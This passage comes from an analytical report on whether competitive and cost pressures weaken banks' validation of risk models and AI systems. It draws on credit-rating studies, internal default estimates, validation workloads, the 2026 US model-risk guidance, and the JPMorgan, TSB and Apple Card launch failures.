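Studies of other ratings also disagree. Becker and Milbourn cite a finding by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only rating agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

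Competition appears to have improved the work of stock analysts, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite. They suggest two reasons why analysts might differ from rating agencies. Analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice, while a rating agency earns its money from the company it rates. Analysts also make short-term predictions that investors can soon check, while a rated bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

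The bank that pays a validator will also use the model, which should encourage accuracy. A chatbot that misstates fees may produce complaints within days, whereas errors in a credit model take much longer to show. If the reputation theory is right, competition should therefore do more damage to tests of credit models than to tests of chatbots. The ratings evidence is too disputed to support a much stronger conclusion.

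### Banks' own estimates of default risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Since 2007, German banks with approved models have been able to influence how much capital they need. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula sets a lower capital requirement when the estimate is lower. The bank's own staff build and maintain these models, so this case is much closer to AI testing in a bank than emissions tests or credit ratings are.

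*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones, where its estimates did not affect its capital requirement. The study compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two banks, one of which had moved the loan to the new rules while the other was still waiting. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year, but the estimates under the new rules were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

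In every year from 2008 to 2012, the default rate on loans under the new rules was also higher than the banks had estimated. The average estimate was 1.8%, while actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans still under the old rules, the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7bn more capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76%.

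The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged an average of 8.8% interest on them, compared with 7.9% on loans under the old rules. These rates had to be calculated from other records, which was possible for only a small part of the sample.

The models under the new rules ranked borrowers by risk better than the models still awaiting approval did. Their main fault was predicting too few defaults overall. A validator who looked mainly at ranking could have approved them in good faith.

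Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks simply lowered their estimates when a loan moved to the new rules. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The researchers suggest that the reform changed how banks used their models. For example, staff may have had less reason to record bad news that did not appear in a borrower's accounts. If so, a model can become less accurate after approval without anyone falsifying a number, and a test before launch would not catch the decline.

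US data show a similar pattern. Large loans are often shared among several banks, each of which reports its own default estimate to supervisors. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks for 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower (the median estimate was 0.7%). Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in default estimates between banks with little capital and those with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement for a typical loan by about a third.

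A bank with little capital may simply be more optimistic than its peers. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and the relation remained. They also found that the default estimates of low-capital banks explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they left out of their estimates. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same main findings. The study's chief weakness is that it compares a bank's estimates with those of other banks, not with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also on a trial run, so their estimates did not yet determine their required capital.

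Banks can disagree about a borrower for innocent reasons. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences among nine big US banks, but only a few had systematically high or low default estimates. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to the banks' credit models and access to private information, as well as their incentives. A low estimate for one loan is therefore weak evidence that a bank has cut corners.

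In all these studies, banks have an incentive to save capital, and even a bank with no rivals would have that incentive. Competition may strengthen it, because a bank that needs less capital can offer cheaper loans or lend more. In Germany, the banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. But neither Behn and colleagues nor Plosser and Santos compared banks that faced strong competition with banks that faced little. Their results support the claim that a bank's internal checks can fail when money is at stake, but don't show how much of the pressure comes from rivals.

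The bias was largest where banks had the most room for judgement. In Germany it was greater under the advanced version of the rules, which let banks estimate both the chance of a default and the loss from one. In the US, its link with low capital was stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less about. At the New York garages, too, competition affected results mainly for the cars that were easiest to pass dishonestly.

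Tests of generative AI depend heavily on judgement because the testers choose the questions and grade the answers. A team that wants to launch can lower the measured error rate by choosing easier questions, and may do so without realising it. Researchers would find this harder to detect than a low default estimate, because a chatbot's answers have no equivalent of a recorded default. They could still copy Plosser and Santos's method by asking several banks that use the same vendor's model to test it on the same questions, then comparing the error rates the banks report.

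### Banks with stronger risk functions

If internal checks weaken under pressure, it matters whether the people doing them have the independence and authority to resist. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied whether banks with stronger, more independent risk functions took less risk.

A link of that kind would fit the idea of effective challenge but would be hard to apply to AI testing. Most of a bank's risk comes from lending and investment decisions that have little to do with testing a particular model. Banks also choose how much power to give their risk managers. A cautious board may appoint a strong chief risk officer and also avoid risky loans, so giving the risk officer at a bolder bank more power might reduce risk less than a comparison of the two banks suggests.

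## Validation workload and the choice of what to test

Even validators with full independence and authority can test only as much as their hours allow. When a bank adds AI systems but keeps the same validation team, the team has to spend less time on each system, leave some untested, or delay launches. The bank can also reduce the workload by deciding that a system is not a model, in which case the validators may never see it.

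### A capacity calculation

The figures below are illustrative. A bank has 20 validators, each with 40 weeks a year for validation, so the team has 800 weeks. Validating the bank's existing models takes all of them. The business lines then propose 60 AI systems that need five weeks of validation each.

| Systems | Number | Weeks for each | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk models | 40 | 10 | 400 |
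| Medium-risk models | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Low-risk models | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| New AI systems | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| All systems | 240 | | 1,100 |

The bank now has 1,100 weeks of validation work and a team with 800 weeks available. If it cuts every validation by the same proportion, each loses 27% of its time, so a ten-week validation shrinks to 7.3 weeks. In the earlier model of testing time, where testing removes risk at a rate *k* of 0.15 a week, this cut raises the risk left in that system at launch by half. If the bank launches the AI systems without validation, its older models keep their full testing time, but each AI system carries about 2.1 times the risk that five weeks of testing would have left. If the bank holds the AI systems until the team can validate them, the team ends the year with a backlog that would take all 20 validators four and a half months to clear.

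The bank could also cut 1.25 weeks of testing from every system, which would take an eighth of the time from high-risk models and more than half from low-risk ones. If all systems are equally easy to test and the original times were well chosen, this does the least damage, because one more week of work would prevent the same expected loss on any system. It still raises the remaining risk in every system by about a fifth.

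Seven or eight more validators would close the gap, at a total cost of about $1.9m a year if each costs $250,000. Holding back one AI system for four and a half months would cost about $7.8m at the baseline delay cost of $0.4m a week. A bank mainly worried about delays should therefore hire more validators. If its team stays the same size while the work grows, the more likely reasons are a tight budget, a shortage of qualified people, or managers who expect to launch without full validation anyway.

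### What banks report about their workload

Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work with flat resources. Another article from the study, *From gatekeeper to coach*, refers to resource cuts, so some teams may have shrunk. Some teams manage 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank has 2,500 to 4,999.

Risk.net reported in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* that banks complained of spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance, and feared that their teams could not meet internal and regulatory demands. Banks have an interest in saying this because they would like lighter rules, but an older survey makes the complaint plausible.

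In 2024 the Risk Management Association published a survey of 100 senior risk managers, most of them at North American banks. The average bank had 175 models, split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk. Half of the banks validated their highest-risk models every two years. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five. A bank with 175 models and those intervals would carry out about 60 validations a year, about half of them on moderate-risk or low-risk models. High-risk models probably take more hours each, so they would still account for most of the work.

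The RMA survey also found that banks with more than $250bn in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. When asked what stopped them from expanding validation, 69% of respondents named cost and 56% named talent. Cost pressure can therefore limit testing through the annual budget even if no manager decides to cut a particular test short, so a researcher who looked only for shortened tests would miss it.

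The banks had improved on another measure, as the share that kept validation in an independent control group rose from 64% in 2022 to 85% in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect a different mix of respondents. Independence also does little for an understaffed team, which can object to a bad model but may not have time to discover its flaws.

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* has more recent figures from a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The number of validations had grown by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation over the following year. If a team neither grew nor worked faster, 10% more validations would leave about 9% less time for each.

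Teams may well work faster, though. McKinsey, which advises banks on this work, estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. A 30% reduction would let the same team carry out 43% more validations, enough to absorb almost four years of workload growth at 10% a year. Such reductions are most plausible for routine work, such as writing reports and running standard statistical tests. Generative AI needs new tests, which most banks in the survey had yet to build. Only 18% of the European banks had validation standards and procedures for generative AI, and 4% had dedicated validation tools, although many more were working on them. A quarter had set up special teams to validate generative and agentic systems.

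Some banks use one language model to grade another's answers, so they can check far more answers than people could read. Risk.net found that few lenders let automated grading approve a system without a person involved. This protects quality, but a bank can still approve only as many systems as its human reviewers can handle.

Risk.net's study found that banks' validation of their traditional models was strong before launch, but that their arrangements afterwards were weaker. Many banks had no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model, one they rank among their most important. When a model breached its limits, even some large lenders decided case by case whom to tell and what to do.

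The gaps were more basic for generative AI. A third of the banks kept no logs for their generative AI models, and few systematically reviewed the prompts from staff or customers. Without logs, a bank cannot count how often a chatbot gave a wrong answer, so it cannot learn whether its testing before launch was good enough. Few banks formally tested whether the people who review AI outputs catch errors. The largest global banks and some newer challengers used tools for this, while others relied on judgement.

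These findings support the claim that testing of generative AI is weak at many banks today. They give less support to the claim that testing has declined, because Risk.net has no earlier study of the same 44 banks to compare with. If the workload grows while resources stay flat, validators would normally have less time for each system, but a bank could offset that by automating or by dropping needless reviews.

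### AI bought without the usual checks

*Pressure, FOMO*, a May 2026 American Banker article, describes large US banks buying AI faster than they can check it. It reports that shareholders, investors and analysts want banks to become more efficient and show a return on their AI spending. A former banker said this pressure forces technology managers to buy and use AI models that have not gone through the normal due diligence and testing, and that some private equity firms were pushing bank directors to adopt products that nobody had fully vetted.

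That would be direct evidence that pressure reduced pre-deployment testing, if others could confirm it. But American Banker did not name the former banker, who now works for a technology company that deals with banks. Other complaints came from anonymous posts on technology websites. In one, a manager of software developers at a big bank described colleagues who promised to finish two-quarter projects within a month.

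Most of the named sources sell products or advice. Moshe Sambol of Lightrun, which makes debugging software, said that AI was producing code faster than it could be checked. Lightrun's survey found that engineers in finance spent 39% of their working week debugging AI-written code. Keri Smith of the consultancy Accenture spoke of "urgency" and "competitive pressure", and said that some of the banks earning the best returns from AI had deliberately chosen to move imperfectly and adjust quickly. Theo Lau, who co-founded the advisory firm Unconventional Ventures, said that some banks are moving at a good pace but many more cannot get beyond pilot projects.

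The article also leaves the source of the pressure unclear, since even a bank with no rivals could have impatient shareholders. Investors compare banks, so competition for their approval may have the same effect as competition for customers, but on different systems. A bank trying to impress investors has most reason to rush projects that it can announce or that promise large savings, whether or not customers would leave over them.

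### Leaving systems out of the inventory

A bank can avoid the validation queue by not classifying a system as a model. Risk.net's opinion article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* describes how this happened with Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant built on OpenAI's language model. Most banks classified Copilot and other generative AI applications as productivity tools and skipped validation while SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance, was still in force.

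According to the article, most people in the industry thought this was right. They argued that banks had to keep up in adopting the technology, and they saw validation as an obstacle. This is some of the clearest evidence that worries about keeping up affected what banks tested, but it is a journalist's summary of opinion, and the same people had another reason for their view. SR 11-7 called for banks to examine a model's conceptual soundness and compare its results with outcomes, which is hard to do with a system that seldom gives the same answer twice. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", referring to the general-purpose models on which others build applications.

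Before the agencies withdrew SR 11-7, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated generative AI by default, including assistants such as Copilot. They compete with the other large US banks for much of the same business, so competition did not force every bank to skip validation. The two banks may have had larger validation teams or more cautious managers. Risk.net did not report how thorough their tests were.

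In RMA's surveys, the share of banks with AI or machine-learning tools that included them in the model inventory fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. In 2024, 44% of respondents said they always validated such tools and 12% said they never did. Yet 61% thought AI tools were no different from a classic model for validation purposes.

The fall from 90% to 66% is evidence that coverage shrank, but banks may not have tested the same tools any less. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of the tools banks owned in 2024 were of a kind few had owned two years earlier. RMA attributed the fall partly to what banks were learning about how generative AI differs from other models. A bank that still listed its old credit and fraud models but left out a new writing assistant would have contributed to the decline. The survey included no question about competition.

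### What the 2026 US guidance changed

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which bankers call SR 26-2 after the number of the letter that introduced it. The agencies kept the main parts of the old approach, including validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but applied it to a narrower range of banks and systems.

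The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30bn in assets. Smaller banks can generally rely on their own internal practices. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models, or one whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

The definition of a model is also narrower. The agencies added the word "complex" and removed mathematical theory from the types of theory that can qualify a quantitative method as a model. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that blocks a card after five wrong PINs is therefore not a model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies wanted to reduce the number of systems covered and help banks that had been unsure whether certain tools counted.

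Among the systems that remain, the amount of oversight depends on materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is the importance of the task. A model used to meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one used for something else. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

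This responds to complaints about excessive reviews. It also gives a business line in a hurry more to gain from the decision about materiality. In Britain, validators independently reassess the tier that a model owner proposes. The US agencies did not ask for an equivalent check, although effective challenge could cover it.

Under SR 26-2, validation "generally" takes place before a bank first uses a model. A bank may use a model earlier in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need". It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. SR 11-7 also allowed temporary exceptions, but with a deadline for completing the validation. SR 26-2 sets no deadline and does not define urgency, so a head of lending could argue that a rival's launch creates an urgent need.

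Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two texts, also notes a change in how the agencies assess independence. Under SR 11-7 they already judged it by results as well as structure. They now look at how rigorous and effective a review is, and no longer treat the bank's organisation chart as a sign of the review's quality. Validators still need enough independence and standing to get a model changed, but a bank looking for savings could now more easily defend merging its validation team with another group.

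The agencies also stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says supervisors may still act when poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds a qualifier, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Management Solutions found no sentence in SR 11-7 equivalent to the agencies' statement.

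This may weaken validators inside the bank even if supervisors never test how far the promise goes. A validator who wants four more weeks can no longer warn that examiners would object to a shorter review, and must instead persuade managers that it would be unsafe. In the earlier model of testing time, a bank that expects less trouble from supervisors expects to lose less from a failure, so it tests for less time.

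The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they considered these systems novel and quickly changing. They said a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Other kinds of AI remain covered. For example, a set of several hundred decision trees used to approve personal loans still counts as a model under SR 26-2, but a language model used to assess the same applicants may not.

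### Guidance since April 2026

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC announced that they would soon publish a request for information (a formal call for comments) on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies were still planning the request on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a client note from the consultancy CRA.

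Supervisors were paying attention to generative AI in the meantime. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that skipped validation might therefore have to explain why to an examiner, even without a written standard.

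State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, wrote down what examiners might ask about AI ahead of the federal agencies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. Most US banks have far less than $30bn in assets, so many of those with the least federal guidance on models could face these questions from their state.

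The OCC's framework for examiners followed in November. It is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Morrison Foerster's summary says the framework suggests that a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after material changes, and may document which data the system can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. The principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the system's potential consequences and rate of change.

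These suggestions are optional, and the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

The November framework is also partly inconsistent with SR 26-2, the April guidance. The OCC's example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions would probably fall outside the April guidance, both because it is agentic AI and because it follows fixed rules. A bank that used the April definition to decide which systems its validators review could therefore miss one that the OCC described in November as potentially high-risk.

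Some politicians want stricter rules. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI, Pape reported in September. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator argued that the policies could hinder oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

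### The case for validating generative AI anyway

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argued in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026 that banks should classify both a generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma told Risk.net that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but that validation can still reveal risks specific to generative AI, such as invented facts and opaque reasoning.

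This partly answers the executive who thought Copilot could not be validated. A bank can find out whether a language model summarises customer complaints accurately without understanding the whole model. Testers can collect several hundred real complaints, have staff write down the facts that a good summary of each must contain, and count the facts that the model's summaries omit or invent. The result would apply only to that task, so the bank would have to repeat the work for others. If thousands of employees used an assistant in different ways, the bank could test only the most common or most dangerous uses.

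Sharma did not think validation would be enough, because it cannot be as exhaustive as it is for a system that always gives the same answer. Sharma therefore also recommended a library of approved prompts and human review of outputs. These recommendations rest on tests whose results Sharma withheld for confidentiality, so others cannot easily judge how many errors validation would catch.

Banks may also have a commercial reason to keep validating. Risk.net's opinion article points out that supervisors often let banks develop their own methods and later turn them into expectations, as happened with SR 11-7. If they do the same with generative AI, a bank that skipped validation would later have to test systems its staff already depend on. Stanley (2026) similarly argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must manage the risks of these systems whether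 or not regulators publish guidance. It is uncertain how much weight managers give to a possible future rule, especially if a competitor is gaining customers now.

### Two readings of the narrower scope

Supporters of a narrower scope can argue that it improves testing. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter approach to low-risk uses of AI. If validators spend less time on spreadsheets and minor models, they have more time for the systems that could do serious harm. Excluding generative AI may also spare banks from applying tests designed for credit models to chatbots, where a pass might mean little. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

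Critics can reply that the agencies removed the systems that banks are adopting fastest and know least about testing. In the illustrative bank, the 60 AI systems are a quarter of all systems but would need more than a quarter of the validation work. A manager worried about rivals also has the strongest motive to avoid delaying these systems.

The effect depends on what a bank does with the time it saves. Suppose the illustrative bank stops validating its low-risk models and leaves out all 60 AI systems. Its workload falls to 640 weeks, so its 20 validators have 160 weeks to spare. They could give each AI system 2.7 weeks of voluntary testing, or each high-risk model four extra weeks. The bank could also dismiss four validators to save money. A bank under heavy cost pressure is more likely to do this, and its high-risk models would then get no more attention than before.

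Researchers could tell these cases apart by comparing the hours banks spent on each high-risk model, and the size of their validation teams, before and after April 2026. Risk.net's finding of flat resources and a growing AI workload suggests that few banks have much time to spare. The Copilot decisions and the fall in RMA's inventory figures came before SR 26-2, so the new guidance cannot have caused them, though it may have made an existing practice easier to defend.

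### Different rules in different countries

*Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* reports that most banks in Risk.net's study expected supervisors to ease their scrutiny of model risk in the US and tighten it in Europe. Britain had already moved towards tighter scrutiny. McKinsey found that the broad definition of a model in SS1/23, the UK supervisory statement, had led banks to bring more systems into model risk management.

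Canada's banking and insurance supervisor also counts AI and machine-learning methods as models in its Guideline E-23, which applies to both insurers and banks. In 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and AI agents across the financial sector. Both authorities expect firms to adjust their controls to the risk, so they need not validate every tool at length, even under a broad definition.

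The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems partly by their use. Systems are high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or if they assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before releasing the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system counts as the provider. Car insurance pricing and ordinary customer-service chatbots are not classed as high-risk, even though their errors can be expensive.

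A language model that scores loan applicants would be high-risk in the EU because of its use, but outside SR 26-2 because of its technology. US lending law would still apply to its decisions. International banks may test to the strictest standard everywhere, which would spread European rules to their US customers, or they may run separate processes in each market. With separate processes, researchers could compare how long the same bank tests the same system under each set of rules. This would hold the bank's technology and skills constant, but researchers would still have to allow for differences in competition between the two markets.

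## Launch deadlines and incomplete tests in three bank failures

Banks seldom publish their reasons for launching a system on a particular date. Investigations made some of those reasons public after three expensive failures: JPMorgan's new risk model in 2012, TSB's move to a new IT platform in 2018, and the 2019 launch of Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. None involved modern AI, but they are worth studying because investigators had access to internal documents and published much of what managers knew before launch. Comparable records for AI systems are scarce.

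Investigators looked at these launches because they went wrong. Other banks may have skipped the same tests under the same pressure and had no trouble. The cases can therefore show how pressure reaches testers, but not how often it does harm.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350bn of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. In early 2012 its London traders bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bet lost at least $6.2bn that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The press nicknamed the trader behind the positions the "London Whale".

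Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100m at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100m on about one trading day in twenty, or 12 to 13 days a year. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses on those days will be. Banks set limits on VaR, and a trader who reaches the limit can sell positions, ask for a higher limit, or look for a way to measure risk that gives a lower number.

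The investment office breached its VaR limit and obtained a temporary increase. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it then won approval for a new VaR model and used it to take on more risk. The temporary increase created a deadline because the office needed a lower VaR reading before the old limit returned.

The new model cut the office's reported risk by 50% overnight, according to a summary of the Senate findings in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Nobody lowered the limit to match. If VaR rises in proportion to position size, a model that halves VaR lets traders double their position before reaching the same limit.

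At the start of 2012, the office was also under orders to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. A model that produces lower risk estimates can reduce that figure without the bank selling any assets. The Senate investigators accused JPMorgan of changing its models to work around capital rules. They published emails in which one of the bank's quantitative specialists explained how to rearrange the modelling so that it masked the growing risk, Dawn reported.

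The VaR calculation ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's internal model reviewers called this process "error prone", but a risk committee approved the model, and the bank never automated the work. In January 2013 the bank's task force reported some evidence that pressure from the investment office had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

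One of the spreadsheets miscalculated how far a rate had moved. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. A rise from 100 to 104 would have been recorded as 2.0% (4/204) instead of 3.9% (4/102). This error reduced the VaR, though the task force could not establish by how much, and the new method may have lowered the figure for other reasons.

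A validator could have found the mistake by independently recalculating one day's movements. The overnight fall was also a warning, since the office had not halved its positions. The Senate investigators later recommended that supervisors investigate any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

The model reviewers could have refused approval until the bank automated the calculation, and SR 11-7, then less than a year old, gave them grounds to do so. The investment office's own risk managers could also have objected, but some did not think they were independent enough to challenge the office. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. When another of the bank's risk models estimated that losses could reach $6.3bn, a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey.

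Dawn reported that JPMorgan told the OCC, its main supervisor, about the limit breaches and the change of model, and that the OCC raised no concerns at the time. The OCC later called the way the bank had put the model into use "shocking".

Competition is a poor explanation for this failure. The investment office had no customers who could leave for a rival, and no competitor was about to launch a better VaR model. Investors do compare banks' returns, but even a bank with no rivals would want to save capital. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), a set of slides, blamed poor judgement, poor execution and a failure to report problems upwards, and noted that scrutiny had not kept up with changes in the office's activities. The bank had an interest in presenting the loss as one office's mistake, but the Senate investigators, who did not, also described managers who disregarded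 limits.

### TSB's move to a new platform

TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group but kept running on a copy of Lloyds' IT system. It paid Lloyds, a competitor, about £100m a year in licence fees to use it, according to Increment's *What broke the bank* (2019). Each week of delay in leaving the system therefore cost TSB roughly £1.9m.

Sabis, the IT subsidiary of TSB's Spanish owner, Banco Sabadell, built the new platform and was to operate it. In March 2016, with the project already several months behind, TSB adopted a master plan to complete the move by the end of 2017, a target it had made public. A "left-to-right" plan estimates how long each task will take and uses those estimates to set the finishing date. TSB did too little of this and worked too much backwards from the finishing date, which leaves less time for the last stage of a software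 project, usually testing.

TSB insisted throughout that it would move its customers to the new platform only when it was ready, and it transferred them on the weekend of 22 April 2018, almost four months after the original target. The platform failed immediately. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reported that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, and that fraudsters took advantage of the confusion.

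TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm found that the platform was "neither stable nor complete" and that Sabis was not ready to operate it, according to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*.

The most important gap in the testing concerned TSB's two new data centres. Sabis had recommended testing only one of them to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. A test on one centre cannot reveal a wrong setting in the other. Tech Monitor reported that Slaughter and May identified the configuration of the two centres as a significant contributor to the disruption.

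The decision to spare the cash machines avoided a short interruption that customers would have complained about, but it left in place a fault that nobody could see until launch. Banks that worry about their reputation may often make this choice, because customers notice immediately when a test disrupts service but not when it prevents a failure.

TSB also moved almost all its customers in one weekend. This made the incomplete tests more dangerous because the bank would have little time to react if something went wrong. The US trading firm Knight Capital also had little time to react when it released faulty trading software in 2012. Slaughter and May concluded that TSB's board had not properly discussed the decision to move almost everyone at once. According to Tech Monitor, neither the board nor the executives appear to have sought advice on it from their outside advisers.

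IBM described a slower method it had used at another financial organisation. It ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what went wrong. It then opened the new system to project members, staff and selected groups of customers before the full launch, Computer Weekly reported. IBM sells this kind of work, so it had a reason to recommend a more elaborate process. Still, the approach lowers the cost of delay, as does the gradual chatbot launch described earlier.

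### Who approved the TSB launch

TSB's board could have postponed the move again. It asked some relevant questions, but Slaughter and May thought it had failed to put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives. The directors may also have lacked information. Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that if the findings were right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" by testing only one data centre and had kept this from the board. Richard Meddings, the chairman, apologised to customers but said the review "doesn't paint the full picture", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019).

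Much of the board's confidence rested on Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer. He assured the directors that the supplier, Sabis, was ready, without adequately considering whether this needed further investigation. The Bank of England found that he had also failed to ensure that TSB kept reassessing Sabis's capacity and obtained enough evidence that it was ready to run the platform.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for breaching a rule between March 2016 and the day of the migration. Its *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600 before a 30% discount for settling early. The rule makes senior managers personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements and standards. The fine equals about seven hours of TSB's licence fees, but an executive who has to pay it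 personally may compare it with a salary or bonus, and then takes some risk by assuring others that a system is ready.

TSB's two regulators had already fined the bank itself £48.65m in December 2022. The disruption affected 5.2 million customers, some for more than six months, and TSB paid £32.7m in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The total cost to TSB before the fine was £330m, including compensation and fraud losses, as Lunn reported, and would have paid for more than three further years on Lloyds' system.

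A bank that competes on cost has a reason to escape a fee of £100m a year, but a bank with no competitors would want to save the money too. The fee explains TSB's hurry better than it explains why Sabis left one of the two data centres out of its tests. TSB moved almost four months late and still had not tested both centres, so a longer schedule alone would not have been enough. In terms of the earlier model of testing time, the extra weeks removed little risk because the tests did not cover the part of the system that had the fault. Weak oversight of a supplier explains the incomplete testing at least as well as competition does. The ownership structure may have made that oversight harder, because TSB's executives had to challenge a sister company that their shareholder had chosen.

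### Apple Card and the price of delay

Goldman Sachs agreed in December 2017 to lend the money for Apple Card and to investigate disputes, such as a complaint that a shop had charged the wrong amount. Apple designed the screens that customers used, including the screen for reporting a problem. The contract set a target launch date of 1 March 2019. It also let Apple seek $25m in damages for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, according to the *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency.

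Spread evenly, $25m for 90 days is a delay cost of about $1.9m a week, which would cut testing at the illustrative bank described earlier from 11.9 weeks to less than three. But when the penalty falls due in 90-day blocks, a firm with two months left in a block can keep testing at no extra charge, while a firm with one week left has a strong reason to launch before the block ends.

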